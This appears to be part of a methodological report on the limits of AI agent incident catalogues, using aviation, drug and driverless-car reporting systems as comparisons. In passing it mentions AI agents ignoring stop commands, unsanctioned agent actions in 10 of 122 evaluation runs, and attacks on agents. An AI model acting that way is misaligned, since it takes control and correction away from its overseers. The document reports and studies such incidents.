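Older reporting systems have had the same problem for decades, and the people who run them mostly refuse to derive rates from the reports. NASA runs one of these, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, for the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner hit a mountaintop near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. The system has received over 2.3 million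 reports since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

Reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and confidential, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The reports therefore partly reflect who wants protection, and NASA doesn't verify them. For these reasons, the FAA advises that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

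According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. It would be wrong to read that fall as a 39% improvement in safety, or the recovery as a deterioration. The same mistake is easier to make with AI agents because nobody can directly see how many are in use.

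NASA uses the reports to find hazards, and has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix them. In one recent case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that crews could misread. In another, the FAA corrected a discrepancy between two charts. Both problems could be addressed without knowing how often pilots had made the mistake. The reports also contributed to the 1981 rule that bars cockpit crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

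A survey is the more natural way to get a rate, because the researchers choose whom to ask and can count the people who had nothing to report. NASA also tried this, with a large survey of pilots. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports a review's conclusion that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends. Asking a sample is still the right approach, but a questionnaire alone is not enough.

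The Yellow Card scheme, to which the observatory compares itself, works much like NASA's system. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs it, asks doctors and patients to report a side effect even if they only suspect that a medicine caused it. The agency states in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request on information regarding the population of the UK* (2021) that the data can't be used to calculate rates of side effects or compare the safety of two drugs. Reporting rises with publicity and is usually highest in a medicine's first year or two on the market.

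AI models may well follow the same pattern. A new model attracts curious users who post everything odd it does, while the same faults in an older model no longer surprise anyone. A catalogue would then make each new model look worse than its predecessor does by that time. Comparing two models by their number of entries is therefore even riskier than comparing two years.

The MHRA uses the cards to spot previously unknown problems, then weighs them with other evidence before acting. Similarly, if several unrelated users describe an agent ignoring a stop command, its developer has good reason to investigate, however many others never had the problem.

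### Would mandatory reporting help?

A legal duty to report would mainly improve disclosure, which is one of the funnel's six stages. It can't make a company report what it hasn't noticed. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A duty to report also doesn't supply the number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate. Makers and importers of medical devices must report certain problems to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because some are missing and nobody knows how often people use the devices.

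Existing AI laws are narrow and don't create public records. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities, who have no mandate to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 covers a handful of developers and doesn't require public disclosure either. So a catalogue built from public sources might gain very little from either law.

When companies must disclose publicly, they disclose what the rule requires. American securities law, for example, requires listed companies to describe risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

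Driverless cars in the United States crashed less often per mile in 2025 than in 2024, but someone with only the crash reports would have concluded the opposite. Since 2021, American companies have had to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a rise of 90%. Over the same period, the distance driven grew from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

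The mileage figures are the weak point, because no law required companies to report them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated mileage from an industry association's figures and announcements by Waymo, the largest operator. For 2025 they had to guess Waymo's share of all miles, and used the average of 49% and 68%. Using just one of those shares would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate fell in either case, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

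Requiring companies to report use as well as failures would improve a catalogue more than a stricter duty to report failures alone. For agents, they could report the number of sessions with permission to delete data, send money or act on the open internet. Companies may regard these figures as commercial secrets, but they could give them to a regulator who publishes only the failure rates. Any new duty will also cause a jump in the number of reports, so totals from before and after it shouldn't appear on the same line of a chart.

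### What to publish beside a total

Few catalogues can measure all three factors, but any catalogue can publish what a reader needs to avoid the worst mistakes.

| Publish | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entries by category | A change in the mix can move the total, or the share with harm, while each category stays the same | The Agent Incident Registry's four disclosure classes |
| Denominators, or "unknown" | Without them a total is not a rate | AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
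| Search effort: sources, dates, search terms and changes to them | A wider search finds more | The observatory's 3,391,950 posts over five months |
| Duplicates merged, and the rule for merging | One event can have many reports | The registry merged 115 of its 602 candidates |
| Entries withdrawn or recoded, with dates and reasons | An old total may include events that turned out to be fake or misclassified | OpenAI's dated additions to its account of the Hugging Face break-in |

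Search effort is probably what catalogues neglect most. If editors add a source in March, they should also publish the total without it for the rest of the year, so that readers can compare totals from the same sources.

These details should accompany the number wherever it appears, because someone who sees only a chart on social media won't see a caution on a separate methodology page. The MHRA ends every list of side effects with guidance on how to avoid misreading it, and NASA's collection of drone reports (2026) comes with a memorandum on how to evaluate the data.

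The Agent Incident Registry's figures are enough to write a caption for such a chart: "The registry has 487 records from 17 kinds of source, up to 5 September 2026, after merging 115 duplicates. They include 110 observed attacks or attempts, 92 failures without an attacker, 199 reported flaws and 86 research demonstrations. A further 52 leads had no retrievable source. The number of agents in use is unknown."
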